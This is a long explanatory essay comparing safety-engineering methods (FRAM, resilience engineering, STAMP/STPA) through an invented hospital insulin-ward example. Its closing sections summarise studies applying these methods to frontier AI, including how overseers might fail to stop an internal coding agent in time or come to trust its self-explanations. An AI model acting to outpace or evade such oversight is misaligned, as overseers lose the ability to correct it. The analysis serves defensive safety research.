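The grid rates an organisation as a whole but does not show how the parts of a particular job depend on one another. Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to show this. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025), a paper on the shore-based centres from which people control ships, lists FRAM among the most widely used systemic methods for assessing risk and analysing accidents. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) sets out the steps followed here and illustrates them with the making of cup noodles.

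Analysts start by listing functions, which are things that people, organisations or machines do to produce a result. They should describe work-as-done, so they may need to interview staff and watch them work. Hollnagel suggests starting with four to six main functions and adding details later. For the ward, the main functions might be measuring blood sugar, recommending a dose, confirming it, delivering the insulin and serving lunch.

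The analysts then describe each function by up to six aspects. For "to confirm the dose", they might write the following.

| Aspect | Meaning | On the ward | Link to another function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | Recommendation of eight units | The software recommends a dose |
| Output | What the function produces | Confirmed dose | The pump delivers the insulin |
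| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | Patient's identity established | The nurse checks the wristband |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it runs | Nurse's attention | Managers staff the ward |
| Control | What supervises or regulates the function | Ward protocol | Managers write the protocol |
| Time | How timing affects the function | Lunch at half past twelve | Managers set the timetable, or the kitchen serves lunch |

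In FRAM, any aspect other than an Output must be the Output of another function, so the analysts have to say where "lunch at half past twelve" comes from. According to the protocol, it comes from the timetable, but in practice it depends on the kitchen staff, who don't always keep to it. The rule is valuable here because it can lead analysts to the kitchen even if nobody suspected a problem there.

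To keep the model from growing indefinitely, analysts treat some functions as background, assuming that their results stay constant during the work they are studying. Hollnagel tells analysts to check whether any background function could vary and, if so, to describe it more fully. If they had treated the kitchen as background, they would then add its staffing, its orders and anything else that affects when lunch arrives.

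The second step is to describe how each Output varies. In the simple version, an Output can come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it can be precise, acceptable or imprecise. By default, analysts assume that machines are steady, that people vary often and widely, and that organisations change slowly but by large amounts.

Lunch usually arrives within 15 minutes of the scheduled time. Occasionally it is an hour late, which for most patients means only a longer wait for food. The nurse usually looks for the lunch trolley before confirming the dose, but on busy days confirms it straight away. The software recommends a dose at 12:15 every day, which is on time according to the protocol. In FRAM, however, a precise Output is one that meets the needs of the next function. Eight units at 12:15 are right for a 12:30 meal, but not if lunch arrives at 1:30.

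In the third step, the analysts choose a situation and trace how the variations combine. In this one, a patient returns from the operating theatre just after noon and needs the nurse's attention. The recommendation appears at a quarter past twelve. The nurse trusts the timetable, confirms the dose and goes back to the patient from theatre, and the pump delivers the insulin. Lunch comes at half past one. By then, the patient on the pump has had insulin but no food for more than an hour, and their blood sugar has fallen dangerously low.

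No part failed in the usual sense. The software and pump worked as specified, and the nurse did what works at most lunches. The kitchen was late, but no later than it sometimes is. Hollnagel calls such a combination functional resonance, by analogy with small, well-timed pushes that build up into a large swing. Leveson thinks the analogy is misplaced, and "coincidence" would describe this event just as well.

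Still, the variations may not coincide purely by chance. A day with many operations could make both the kitchen and the nurse busier, so late lunches and hurried checks would tend to happen together. Variations can also cancel out, as when a nurse notices the trolley is missing and holds back the dose.

The last step is to find ways to monitor and manage the variation. Hollnagel's guide gives little detail on how to do this, but the analysts can draw several measures from the model of the ward. The kitchen could send a message whenever lunch is more than 15 minutes late. Managers could teach new nurses to look for the trolley and tell them they are allowed to delay a dose. The hospital could also have the software recommend a dose when someone scans the tray at the bedside, instead of at a fixed time. The dose would then no longer depend on the timetable, but a forgotten scan would leave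 the patient without insulin, so the analysts would need to trace the links again.

FRAM does not estimate how often any of this would happen. Hollnagel describes it as more qualitative than quantitative, because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. Managers choosing between a kitchen message and a new scanner would still need estimates like those in a fault tree.

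### Is FRAM still a chain of events?

Leveson doubts that FRAM is a method of analysis. She regards a FRAM diagram, which shows functions as hexagons joined by lines, as a specification, a description of a system that would still need to be analysed by some other method. She finds it almost identical to SADT, a 1960s diagramming technique that uses rectangles instead. SADT, she says, proved practical only for fairly simple business processes and software. She also points out that listing functions is a way of taking a system apart, and Hollnagel says sociotechnical systems can't usefully be taken apart.

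The last point is correct, and it shows Hollnagel's general claim is too strong. The charge that FRAM involves no analysis is less convincing, because tracing the variations on the ward revealed a danger that the list of functions did not show. But the analysts had to do that tracing themselves, and another team might have traced different links.

Leveson acknowledges that she has no experience with FRAM and says she looked for a published example of its use on a complex real system but found none. Such studies did exist; by 2014, analysts had applied FRAM to an offshore platform, an oil process unit and the Fukushima disaster.

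Her main theoretical objection is that functional resonance is still a linear chain of events, like the one that ends with the bursting tank. She argues that Hollnagel has only changed the explanation of how one event leads to the next, from failure to variation.

Hollnagel's guide, written two years before her critique, contains an answer. He says a FRAM model is not a flow model and its lines show possible links, only some of which will matter on a given day. An Input can start a function, but it does not "cause" the Output, because the Output also depends on the other aspects and the conditions at the time. On the ward, the recommendation prompted the nurse to act, but whether the nurse looked for the trolley depended on the workload.

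This answers the objection for the general model, which covers both the days when the nurse waits and the days when the nurse doesn't. Leveson is right that the events of one particular lunchtime form a sequence, but that seems a minor fault, because an investigator can put the events of any single day in order. It matters more that the method led people to look beyond broken parts in this case.

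Leveson's more serious objection is that analysts can draw only the links they know about, whereas accidents often come from links that nobody understood. Hollnagel's rule about where each aspect comes from helps only in part, because it applies only to the aspects analysts have written down, and he does not require them to fill in all six. If they had left Time blank for both the software and the nurse, his drawing program would have marked nothing as missing, and the model could have passed as complete without the kitchen.

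## Resilience as the capacity to adapt

David Woods, another founder of resilience engineering, studies what people draw on when events go beyond anything planners anticipated. He assumes that every organisation will face such events.

Hollnagel looks at the small adjustments that get a ward through an ordinary lunch. Woods's subject overlaps with this, but he focuses on the day when the nurses have made all their usual adjustments and still have more to do. Nurses who cope smoothly with late lunches all year may have no capacity left when lunch is late, the software is down and two patients are getting worse.

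Summaries of the field can leave out this difference. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, describe resilience engineering as a theory that explains success and failure through Hollnagel's ideas of variability and functional resonance. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, credits Hollnagel with the view that resilience is something a system does rather than something it has. But Woods's list of abilities includes synchronising where Hollnagel's includes monitoring. Synchronising means coordinating people in different roles so that they keep pace with events and don't work against one another.

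### Four meanings of resilience

Woods (2015) grouped the different uses of "resilience" into four concepts. Eisenberg illustrates each with the power grid in *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*. The ward examples below are invented.

| Sense | Meaning | Power grid | Insulin ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Getting back to normal after a disruption | Crews repair failed equipment quickly | Staff give sugar to a patient with low blood sugar, then resume normal care |
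| Robustness | Working through disturbances that designers expected | Composite poles keep lines up in a storm | The ward keeps a spare pump |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretching when a surprise reaches the system's limits | Backup generators supply power in a blackout | Nurses postpone routine jobs and borrow a colleague |
| Sustained adaptability | Staying able to adapt as conditions change over the years | Microgrids, small local networks, let the grid do new things | The hospital rethinks doses and mealtimes whenever the kitchen, software or staffing changes |

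Improving one kind of resilience can weaken another. Composite poles survive more storms than wooden ones, but Eisenberg notes that they cost more and are harder to replace quickly.

The generators are a doubtful example of graceful extensibility. A hospital that buys a generator because it expects blackouts has prepared for a known disturbance, which sounds more like robustness. The generator would be a better example if engineers could reconnect it to run something nobody had planned for. Woods works mostly on this third sense of resilience.

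### Running out of room

Woods's theory of graceful extensibility, set out in 2018, assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Any unit, whether a nurse, a ward or a whole company, can therefore handle only a limited range of events, and sooner or later something will fall outside that range. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016), Woods also writes that the limits keep moving and that people tend to be overconfident about where those limits lie.

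He calls a unit's remaining ability to respond its capacity for manoeuvre. A unit reaches saturation when current demands have used all of this capacity. If performance then collapses suddenly, the unit was brittle. If people instead find new resources, change their priorities and keep the most important work going, they have shown graceful extensibility.

Suppose the ward's four nurses have 240 minutes between them in the hour around lunch, and routine work takes 190. The remaining 50 minutes are their capacity for manoeuvre. Settling a patient who arrives from the operating theatre takes 30 minutes. If lunch is late, the nurses have to recheck eight patients on insulin, which takes three minutes each, or 24 in all. They could absorb either event alone, but both together would take 54 minutes, four more than they have spare.

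The danger is hard to see as it builds. Once the patient from theatre has arrived, everyone is still getting their work done, but only 20 minutes remain. A late lunch that would have been harmless earlier now leaves the nurses four minutes short, and a patient may get insulin without a check.

The nurses could find four minutes by putting off a stock count. Otherwise they need help from another ward, and the nurses there have to decide whether to give it. Woods uses the term reciprocity for one unit's willingness to give up some of its limited time now, trusting that the other will do the same later. Managers can discourage reciprocity by judging each ward only on its own targets.

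Help also takes time to arrange. According to ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, the effort of coordinating can overload people who are already stretched. If a nurse spends six minutes phoning and briefing a colleague who then does ten minutes' work, the ward gains four minutes. If the colleague can spare only five minutes, the ward loses one. The same arithmetic applies to a robotaxi company's support desk when many cars need help at once.

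In aircraft, engineers can measure capacity for manoeuvre more exactly. *Shared Control Between Pilots and Autopilots* (2019) defines it as the range left before the actuators, the devices that move the control surfaces, reach their limits. An autopilot compensating for a fault may hold the aircraft steady while using up that range, so the pilots get little warning. The paper's hypothesis is that pilots take over when the remaining range starts changing in a way unusual for normal flight.

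### Three patterns of breakdown

Woods and Branlat's *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* identifies three ways in which this kind of adaptation breaks down. One is decompensation, in which people keep responding but problems spread faster than they can bring in more resources. In urban firefighting, one of the paper's examples, a commander who waits until another crew is clearly necessary may call it too late, because the crew needs time to arrive. Commanders therefore try to keep some firefighters in reserve.

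People can also work at cross-purposes, when each group does what is sensible for itself but makes matters worse for others. For example, a full hospital ward may protect its patients by refusing new ones, who then have to wait in an emergency department that is also close to saturation. More effort by each group does not solve this problem and may make it worse.

The remaining pattern is getting stuck in outdated methods. Woods's main example is the space shuttle *Columbia*, which broke up in 2003. He argues that NASA managers, under pressure to keep to schedule, discounted evidence that the shuttle was operating well outside its limits. On the ward, nurses might keep trusting the lunch timetable for months after a new caterer had made it unreliable.

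Each pattern needs a different remedy. The fire commander needs to anticipate, the hospital needs its wards to coordinate, and NASA needed to revise its beliefs before an accident forced it to. Extra staff would help most with the first problem and might not help with the last at all.

### Drifting towards the boundary

Capacity for manoeuvre can also shrink over years without anyone deciding to give it up. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) described how, using a diagram of work moving around inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes out of business beyond the first boundary, the workload is more than staff will accept beyond the second, and the work is no longer safe beyond the third.

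Managers cut costs to avoid financial failure, and staff find easier ways to work to avoid overwork. Both pressures tend to move work towards the safety boundary. Day-to-day variation adds to this movement because it gives people many chances to discover quicker methods that seem to do no harm.

Rasmussen's example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987 after leaving port with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. His diagram of the causes includes extra equipment on the ship, excess passengers, overloaded trucks, a berth that required a different docking procedure, and pressure to save time. Different people made the decisions behind these causes at different times, mostly to save money, and none could easily see how their decision combined with the others.

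Safety barriers can make the drift harder to notice. When a system has several defences, skipping one usually has no visible effect. For example, nurses and kitchen managers can each rely on the other's care without knowing it. A nurse who stops looking for the lunch trolley sees no harm as long as the kitchen is on time, and managers who let lunch slip by 20 minutes see no harm if the nurses are still looking.

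Rasmussen doubted that wider safety margins would solve the problem, because people tend to adapt to the extra margin and use it up. Campaigns for a better safety culture counter the drift only while they last. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. On the ward, the dosing screen could show whether the patient's tray had arrived. He saw this as a control problem, which places him closer to Leveson than to Hollnagel.

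However, he cites court reports on Zeebrugge and on the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, which leave out firms that faced the same pressures and had no accident. These cases show that drift can lead to disaster, but not how often it does or how often people notice and correct it.

### What managers would do differently

In *Safety II professionals*, Provan, Woods and colleagues (2020) use these ideas to describe the job of safety staff. They contrast centralised control ("plan and conform") with guided adaptability ("plan and revise"). The table applies this contrast to the ward.

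| Situation | Centralised control | Guided adaptability |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses sometimes delay doses | Find out who departed from the protocol and correct them | Find out what they are adapting to, then decide whether to support it or stop it |
| A ward is short of staff | The ward keeps to its own budget | Safety staff know which people and equipment are available and can have them moved |
| Targets conflict with safety | Any worker may stop unsafe work | Managers plan ahead for what to give up, and praise people who give it up |
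| Nobody is sure how risky a new routine is | Wait for incident reports | Treat the uncertainty as a warning and look into it now |
| Choosing what to learn from | Accidents and near misses | Surprises that staff handled well |

Provan and colleagues use the term "sacrifice judgement" for giving something up for safety. They think a company should celebrate a contract it lost because its bid included the cost of safety.

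Most safety staff do not currently work this way. A survey of 5,495 of them in 12 countries, cited by Provan and colleagues, found that checking compliance, writing procedures and inspecting workplaces were among their most common tasks. Provan and colleagues also say there is no compelling evidence that safety professionals improve safety. The criticism is fair, but they offer no such evidence for their alternative either. They call their proposed role tentative and accept that some safety professionals may find it a tremendous burden.

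Guided adaptability keeps rules and builds on centralised control, but it leaves the hardest question, when to comply and when to adapt, to the people doing the work. Woods warns that people show less initiative if they expect punishment whenever an adaptation looks wrong in hindsight, but that undirected initiative leads them to work against one another. Both risks make the question harder.

On the ward, as a rough rule, compliance suits steps where the danger is well understood and a mistake would be hard to undo, or where colleagues need to know exactly what someone will do. No nurse should improvise on a patient's identity check or the pump's maximum dose. Adaptation suits steps that depend on an assumption that may be false that day, such as giving insulin at 12:15 because lunch comes at 12:30. It is safest when the nurse can easily reverse it, as with a short delay to a mealtime dose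 for most patients.

Adapting can itself be dangerous. *Resilience: some key ingredients* (2025), a blog post about software operations, describes an engineer who fixed a problem by typing commands directly into a live application, which both impressed and terrified the writer. How well such freedom works depends on the judgement of the person using it, so an organisation that wants more of it also has to pay for expertise.

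### Does the theory predict anything?

The theory could easily become circular. If analysts call a hospital brittle because it collapsed, they can't then use its brittleness to explain the collapse. Also, no observation could refute the claim that surprises will eventually come. Woods's main evidence is case studies from intensive care, emergency departments, military history and similar fields, and the researchers mostly knew the outcomes already.

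People could measure a ward's capacity for manoeuvre before anything goes wrong and use it to make predictions. Two wards with the same average workload should perform differently in a crisis if one has less spare time or gets less help from neighbouring wards. A researcher could rank 20 wards on spare time and available help in the autumn, then see which had the most unchecked doses during the winter rush. If the ranking predicted unchecked doses no better than the wards' past error rates did, that would count against the theory.

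The closest thing to such a test comes from software. Cook and Long (2021), in *Building and revising adaptive capacity sharing for technical incident response*, describe an organisation that let teams borrow specialists from one another during incidents. They report that sharing helped the organisation cope with frequent problems of unpredictable severity, "as predicted by Woods' theory". The evidence is encouraging but weak, because it comes from a single case and Cook worked with Woods on the research team that Cook and Allspaw describe in *On adaptive capacity in incident response*.

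Woods also expects that as systems grow and their parts depend more on one another, average performance will improve but large collapses will make up a bigger share of failures. He supports this broader claim with mathematical work by Jean Carlson and John Doyle and with examples such as computer outages that stopped airlines from managing their flights. Others could check the claim against records, and a count of failures over time would be more convincing evidence.

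Some ecosystems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they lose resilience, which ecologists may be able to use as an early warning. *Resilience* (2026) explains that slow recovery leaves a system exposed if another shock arrives before it has recovered. Hospital wards may not behave like lakes or forests, but a hospital could easily test the idea by recording how long each ward takes to get back on schedule after a late lunch. *Below the Surface* (2026) cites a method for tracking the resilience of social organisations in data over time instead of judging it afterwards, and other researchers are trying to measure adaptive capacity in clinical teams.

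EUROCONTROL's *Patterns in How People Think and Work* acknowledges that it is hard to forecast how well an organisation will respond to future challenges. At present, Woods's theory is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting which hospital will fail. He has nonetheless begun applying it to AI agents, and *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) lists capacity for manoeuvre among its design aims for them.

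### How much spare capacity is enough?

Unused capacity looks like waste, and Provan and colleagues acknowledge that organisations tend to remove it to become more efficient. They also repeat Woods's advice that investing in safety matters most when managers believe they can't afford it. A hospital that followed this advice literally would never stop hiring, because it could always add another nurse and the theory gives no figure for how much capacity is enough.

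A hospital can work out how much spare capacity it needs for disturbances that recur. Suppose each of four wards is short-staffed at 5% of lunches, or about 18 a year, and one extra nurse would cover a ward's shortage. Giving every ward its own extra nurse would be expensive. If the shortages are independent, two or more wards will be short at the same lunch about 1.4% of the time, so one shared nurse would be enough on all but about five days a year.

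The benefit of sharing a nurse depends on the wards running short independently, just as the benefit of two checks on a dose depended on the checks failing independently. If kitchen delays cause all the shortages, the four wards run short on the same 18 days, and the shared nurse can help only one ward on each of those days. Before pooling its reserves, a hospital should check whether its wards tend to run short at the same time. If they do, it may be better to fix the shared cause, in this case the kitchen delays.

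A hospital can create some spare capacity by agreeing in advance which work can wait. For example, managers can agree that when a ward has less than 20 minutes of spare time, nurses may leave the stock count and the surgeons will delay the next routine operation. This delays work and postpones operations only on bad days. The threshold needs to be above zero because help takes time to arrive.

Records of late lunches can't show how much reserve to keep for events that nobody has imagined, so the hospital has to rely on judgement, which it can inform with exercises. Some internet companies deliberately cause small failures in their live systems to find out how their engineers cope. A hospital should not experiment on patients, but it could simulate a lunch hour with the software off and one nurse missing, then add problems until the team falls behind. The managers would learn roughly where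 the limit is and what fails first, and could decide whether moving the limit is worthwhile. They should also log each time staff use the reserve during real work, because otherwise a nurse who prevents trouble every week will look idle when managers next look for budget cuts.

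## Designing systems that control hazards

A spare nurse helps a ward cope when lunch is late, but Leveson would first ask why the hospital runs a ward where a late lunch can injure anyone. Under Safety-III, organizations still rely on people to adapt, but engineers and managers are responsible for arranging the work so that ordinary adjustments do no harm.

Safety-III has the same goal as standard safety engineering but, according to Leveson's comparison table, explains accidents differently. Standard practice looks for a chain of failures and the root cause that started it. In Safety-III, accidents result from inadequate control of hazards, causes can form loops, and there is no root cause. Some industries define safety as an acceptable level of risk, whereas Safety-III gives little weight to probabilities.

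### Safe parts in an unsafe system

Engineers have traditionally handled complexity by taking a system apart, studying each piece and adding up the results. This works well for calculating an aircraft's weight. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains that the method works only if each part behaves the same alone as in the whole system, no feedback loops connect the parts, and analysts can examine the interactions two parts at a time.

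Safety rarely meets these conditions because it is an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how the parts of a system interact. Eight units of insulin are safe with lunch and dangerous without it, which nobody could discover by inspecting the pump, the insulin or the lunch separately. The idea comes from systems theory, which the biologist Ludwig von Bertalanffy and scientists in other fields began to develop around the 1920s. Engineers first used the theory on the missile and early-warning systems of the 1950s and 1960s.

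Safety therefore differs from reliability. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers specified. Leveson's example is a gun that fires just as reliably in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert. Firing it is safe in the desert, if it is pointed away from oneself, but not in the mall. Similarly, engineers of the European Ariane 5 rocket reused a navigation unit that had worked safely on Ariane 4, but the new rocket flew a higher trajectory, and the unit contributed to its loss on the first launch.

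Accidents can also happen when every part works. Leveson and Thomas describe a day when rental cars stopped the ferries of Washington State. The rental company had fitted the cars with an anti-theft device that disabled them if they moved with the engine off. The ferries' movement triggered the devices, and the cars could not be driven off, so the ferries had to wait for enough tow trucks to arrive.

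Hospitals need pumps that don't jam, but reliability can sometimes make things worse. On the day of the late lunch, a jammed pump would protect the patient from a confirmed dose that a reliable pump would deliver. Leveson accepts that reliability was a reasonable stand-in for safety when most accidents involved broken parts, but thinks it no longer is. Her evidence is a long series of cases, which shows that accidents happen without failures but not what share of all accidents these are.

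### Controllers, commands and feedback

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is Leveson's account of how such accidents happen. It treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person, a program or an organisation, gives commands to a process and gets feedback about the results. A thermostat, for example, turns on the heating, measures the temperature and turns the heating off when the room is warm enough.

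Every controller also needs a process model, a picture of the state the process is in. In a person, this is usually called a mental model. Many accidents happen because the model is wrong. In 2012, a Tupolev airliner landed so softly in a crosswind in Moscow that the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, and the reverse thrust would not deploy. The pilots expected it to work as usual and raised the engine power to stop sooner, but the aircraft sped up and hit a highway embankment. The actions of both the pilots and the automatic system that withheld reverse thrust would have been right if their process models had been accurate.

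Most controllers are themselves controlled by others. A nurse commands the pump, managers direct the nurse, and regulators oversee the hospital. Leveson calls this arrangement the safety control structure. It depends on accurate feedback reaching the top, and badly chosen incentives can distort that feedback. In some industries, agencies rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. Leveson writes that staff then hid the less serious incidents, so nobody investigated them, and serious accidents increased.

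The control structure also shows investigators where to look. At one hospital, a nurse did not give a drug before a new type of operation, and everyone involved thought someone else was giving it. The electronic record did not show who was responsible, and the handover between doctor and nurse did not cover it. Investigators found these problems, which retraining the nurse would not have fixed, by using Leveson's methods after the same thing had happened three times.

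Leveson uses the *Columbia* accident to illustrate how causes can reinforce one another. Each successful shuttle launch raised expectations, which added to the pressure to launch more often. NASA also cut its safety work, and because no accident followed for a while, managers grew more confident that the cuts were harmless, which made further cuts easier. A chain of events that starts with insulating foam breaking off the fuel tank omits these feedback loops.

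"Control" here is a broad term that covers barriers, training, laws, insurance and workplace culture, and Leveson stresses that it does not mean rigid command. But if anything that might have prevented a loss counts as a control, then every accident involves "inadequate control", and no accident could count against the theory. It makes more sense to judge STAMP by whether it helps people ask useful questions. The main method for asking them in advance is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

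### STPA on the insulin ward

STPA has four steps. Leveson and Thomas recommend starting it before a design is finished, when changes are cheap, but analysts can also apply it to a ward that already has its software and pump.

In the first step, the analysts name the losses that the people involved will not accept. On the ward, these might be that the patient dies or suffers injury, and that the patient's diabetes goes untreated. They then name the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to those losses:

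- H1: The patient has received more insulin than their blood sugar and food call for.
- H2: The patient has received less insulin than they need.

"Lunch is late" and "the nurse is distracted" are causes of hazards, so they are not on the list. Leveson and Thomas warn that analysts who name causes this early tend to overlook others. Analysts next turn each hazard into a constraint, such as "the patient must not receive more insulin than their blood sugar and food require". If the patient does receive too much, a second constraint requires staff to detect the excess and give sugar before the patient comes to harm.

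The analysts also have to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over. For a hospital doing the analysis, that includes the kitchen. A software firm analysing its own product might well leave the kitchen out and take mealtimes as given, so it could miss the late lunch.

The second step is to draw the control structure, which the table below lists in words.

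| Controller | Commands | Feedback | What its process model must get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | Protocol, staffing, mealtimes | Incident reports | How often meals and doses fall out of step |
| Doctor | Prescription, dose limits | Readings and past doses | How the patient responds to insulin |
| Dosing software | Recommended dose | Reading, weight, recent doses, lunch order | When the patient will eat |
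| Nurse | Confirm, change or decline the dose | Reading, recommendation, patient's condition | When the patient will eat |
| Pump | Deliver insulin | Amount delivered | How much is left to deliver |

The table already shows a flaw, since neither the software nor the nurse gets any feedback from the kitchen, though both need information about when the patient will eat.

Leveson and Thomas write that a command in the diagram does not imply obedience, so a recommendation can count as one even though the nurse can decline it. They add that confusing a command with feedback usually makes little difference, because the same problem comes up again in the fourth step.

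In the third step, the analysts go through the commands and ask how each could lead to a hazard. There are four ways.

| How a command can be unsafe | Example on the ward | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The nurse confirms no dose when the patient is eating and has high blood sugar | H2 |
| Giving it is dangerous | The nurse confirms eight units when the patient is fasting for a scan | H1 |
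| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The nurse confirms eight units an hour before lunch arrives | H1 |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The pump stops after three of the eight units | H2 |

Each entry has to state the situation that makes the command unsafe, because a command that was unsafe in every situation would not be in the design.

Leveson and Thomas say that these four categories are provably complete. This is plausible, because someone either gives a command or doesn't, and a command they give can only be wrong in its content, timing or duration. But the categories don't ensure that the list of situations is complete. The analysts have to realize for themselves that a patient might be fasting, asleep or too sick to eat.

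In the fourth step, the analysts look for scenarios that explain each unsafe command. There are several reasons why the nurse might confirm the dose an hour before lunch arrives:

- The screen shows the timetable, and nobody has told the ward about the delay.
- The kitchen phones at 12:20, but the nurse confirmed the dose at 12:16.
- The nurse knows about the delay, but the software has no way to postpone a dose. A declined dose disappears from the screen, so the nurse confirms it to make sure the patient doesn't miss it.

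The analysts also consider safe commands that the system fails to carry out. For example, the nurse might hear about the delay and press "stop", but the pump has lost its wireless connection and keeps delivering insulin.

### What the nurse must be shown

In her 2026 paper, Leveson agrees with Hollnagel that people can catch problems before they become serious, but only if the design meets three conditions, which she takes from Rasmussen. People need information that shows something is wrong, they need it early enough, and they need some way to act on it. Applying these conditions to the ward's scenarios leads to three requirements, with invented times:

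1. Next to the recommended dose, the screen must show whether this patient's tray has arrived and when the nurse last measured the patient's blood sugar. If there is no information about the tray, the screen must show "not known" instead of the scheduled time.
2. The nurse must be able to postpone a mealtime dose. The postponed dose must stay on the screen, and the software must alert the nurse if nobody has dealt with it after 30 minutes.
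3. If the pump has delivered a mealtime dose and no tray arrives within 15 minutes, the software must alert the nurse, who must have sugar within reach and permission to give it without calling a doctor.

The second requirement addresses both hazards, whereas tying the dose to a scan of the tray would address only H1. The third is necessary because stopping the pump cannot remove insulin already under the skin.

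The FRAM analysis also led analysts to the kitchen, but this is weak evidence for either method, because the late lunch was part of the example from the start. STPA's advantage is that analysts can trace each requirement back through a scenario and an unsafe command to a hazard. If managers later want to remove an alert because nurses find it annoying, they can look up what it was for.

Like FRAM, STPA does not estimate how often anything will happen. Leveson and Thomas call it a worst-case method. They suggest ranking its results by the potential losses, but this would rank the three requirements above equally, since all three concern injury to the patient.

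### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that many evaluations have compared STPA with fault trees and other established methods. They say that in every one, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. In some cases, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. They also say that STPA took much less time and money.

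The tests with a hidden accident are the most persuasive, because the analysts' findings can be checked against a real event. But Leveson and Thomas do not give the number of comparisons, scenarios or hours, and they developed and teach the method. A longer list of scenarios is not necessarily better, since some may be trivial or nearly the same. A stronger test would give equally experienced teams the same number of hours to analyze the same system, then have outsiders count how many causes of later accidents each team had found.

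### From aircraft to AI

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) made an early case for applying Leveson's ideas to AI. Dobbe argued that AI safety research had focused too much on the model and too little on the people and institutions that use it. For example, police could use a crime-prediction model that passes every technical fairness test and still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily. If developers then retrain the model on those arrests, the bias feeds back into its predictions.

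Dobbe also lists four things a controller needs to control a process: goals that include safety constraints, a way to affect the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. Dobbe applies these conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The Dutch data protection authority found that officials had used a risk-classification system. According to Dobbe, the system used illegitimate inputs, its model left out what a false accusation would do to a family, and there were no safeguards.

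This diagnosis came after the scandal, so it does not prove that an analysis beforehand would have prevented it. But in STPA, analysts start by asking the people affected which losses they will not accept, and the families would probably have put false accusations near the top of their list.

More recently, researchers have applied STPA to the most capable AI models. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that STPA can identify causes that less structured analysis may miss. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied both STPA and FRAM to a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code, used inside the company that develops it. They examined how people might lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. For the analysis,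 they reconstructed a generic company from public documents.

Their control structure has an oversight team at the top, then the software engineers, then the agent, which changes the company's code. One unsafe control action is shutting the agent down too late. This could happen because the oversight team sees the problem but must follow a slow approval procedure, or because the warning is waiting in a queue. A delayed warning is like the kitchen's phone call at 12:20, which gave correct information too late to be useful.

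Using FRAM, Carlucci and colleagues found dangers that build up more slowly. Reviewers read the agent's explanation with its code, so they may check whether the two match instead of judging the code independently. Over months, the agent's code and tests become part of the standard people use to judge its later work. Staff may also relax several controls at once for the same reason, such as too many false alarms. A problem that gets past one control is then more likely to get past the others, as when the nurse and the dosing software both miss late meals.

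They also used a related method to check published safety plans for missing controls. The plans named someone who could temporarily expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody who could restrict it. The companies may well have such a person without mentioning it in the plans.

The study is better evidence that the methods can be used together than that either is superior. The same researchers applied both, and they have not checked any of the hazards against a company's records. They acknowledge that other analysts would probably draw different control structures and find different hazards. FRAM needed more adjustment than STPA because it assumes that machines vary little, which is not true of AI agents.

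### Hazards that nobody lists

Hollnagel has argued that STAMP does not break with older thinking as much as Leveson claims. Leveson quotes his 2014 book as calling STAMP a "composite linear analysis method", and the white paper by Hollnagel and colleagues likewise places it among the backward-reasoning models. She replies that STAMP is a model of causes and not a method, and that it does not describe losses as chains of failures.

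The loops in her account of *Columbia* show that she is right about the model. Still, each scenario on the ward reads like a short chain: the kitchen is late, nobody tells the nurse, and the nurse confirms the dose. This is a minor fault, as it is with FRAM, because the model covers many possible days. STPA also reasons backwards from bad outcomes, but the analysts only have to imagine those outcomes, so they can do the analysis before anyone is hurt.

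A more serious objection is that analysts can control only the hazards they think of. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can reveal, during development, "unknown unknowns" that engineers used to discover only once a system was in use. Yet Leveson says in her 2020 paper that engineers are now building systems whose unintended behaviour they cannot anticipate. Both can be true if STPA makes surprises rarer without eliminating them. Leveson takes roughly this position in her 2026 paper, where she says that better design can stretch the limits of resilience but not remove them.

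STPA also offers some protection against causes that nobody listed. A sensor that raises an alarm when the patient's blood sugar falls will do so whether the cause is a late lunch, a wrong weight in the record or vomiting after a meal. The analysts need to anticipate low blood sugar, but not every way it could happen. This protection does not extend to hazards missing from their list.

The blog Surfing Complexity traces the dispute between Leveson and resilience engineers to a disagreement about how well designers can predict emergent behaviour. It quotes an unpublished paper in which Leveson wrote that predicting it is "usually possible". Many resilience engineers think that designs will always have gaps and people will have to fill them. The blogger concludes that depending on people to adapt is dangerous and inevitable.

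This seems right, and it suggests how a hospital could use both approaches. If nurses look for the lunch trolley every day, they are making up for a known gap in the design, and the hospital should close it. The nurses would then have more attention for problems that nobody could have designed for.

### Letting AI do the tedious part

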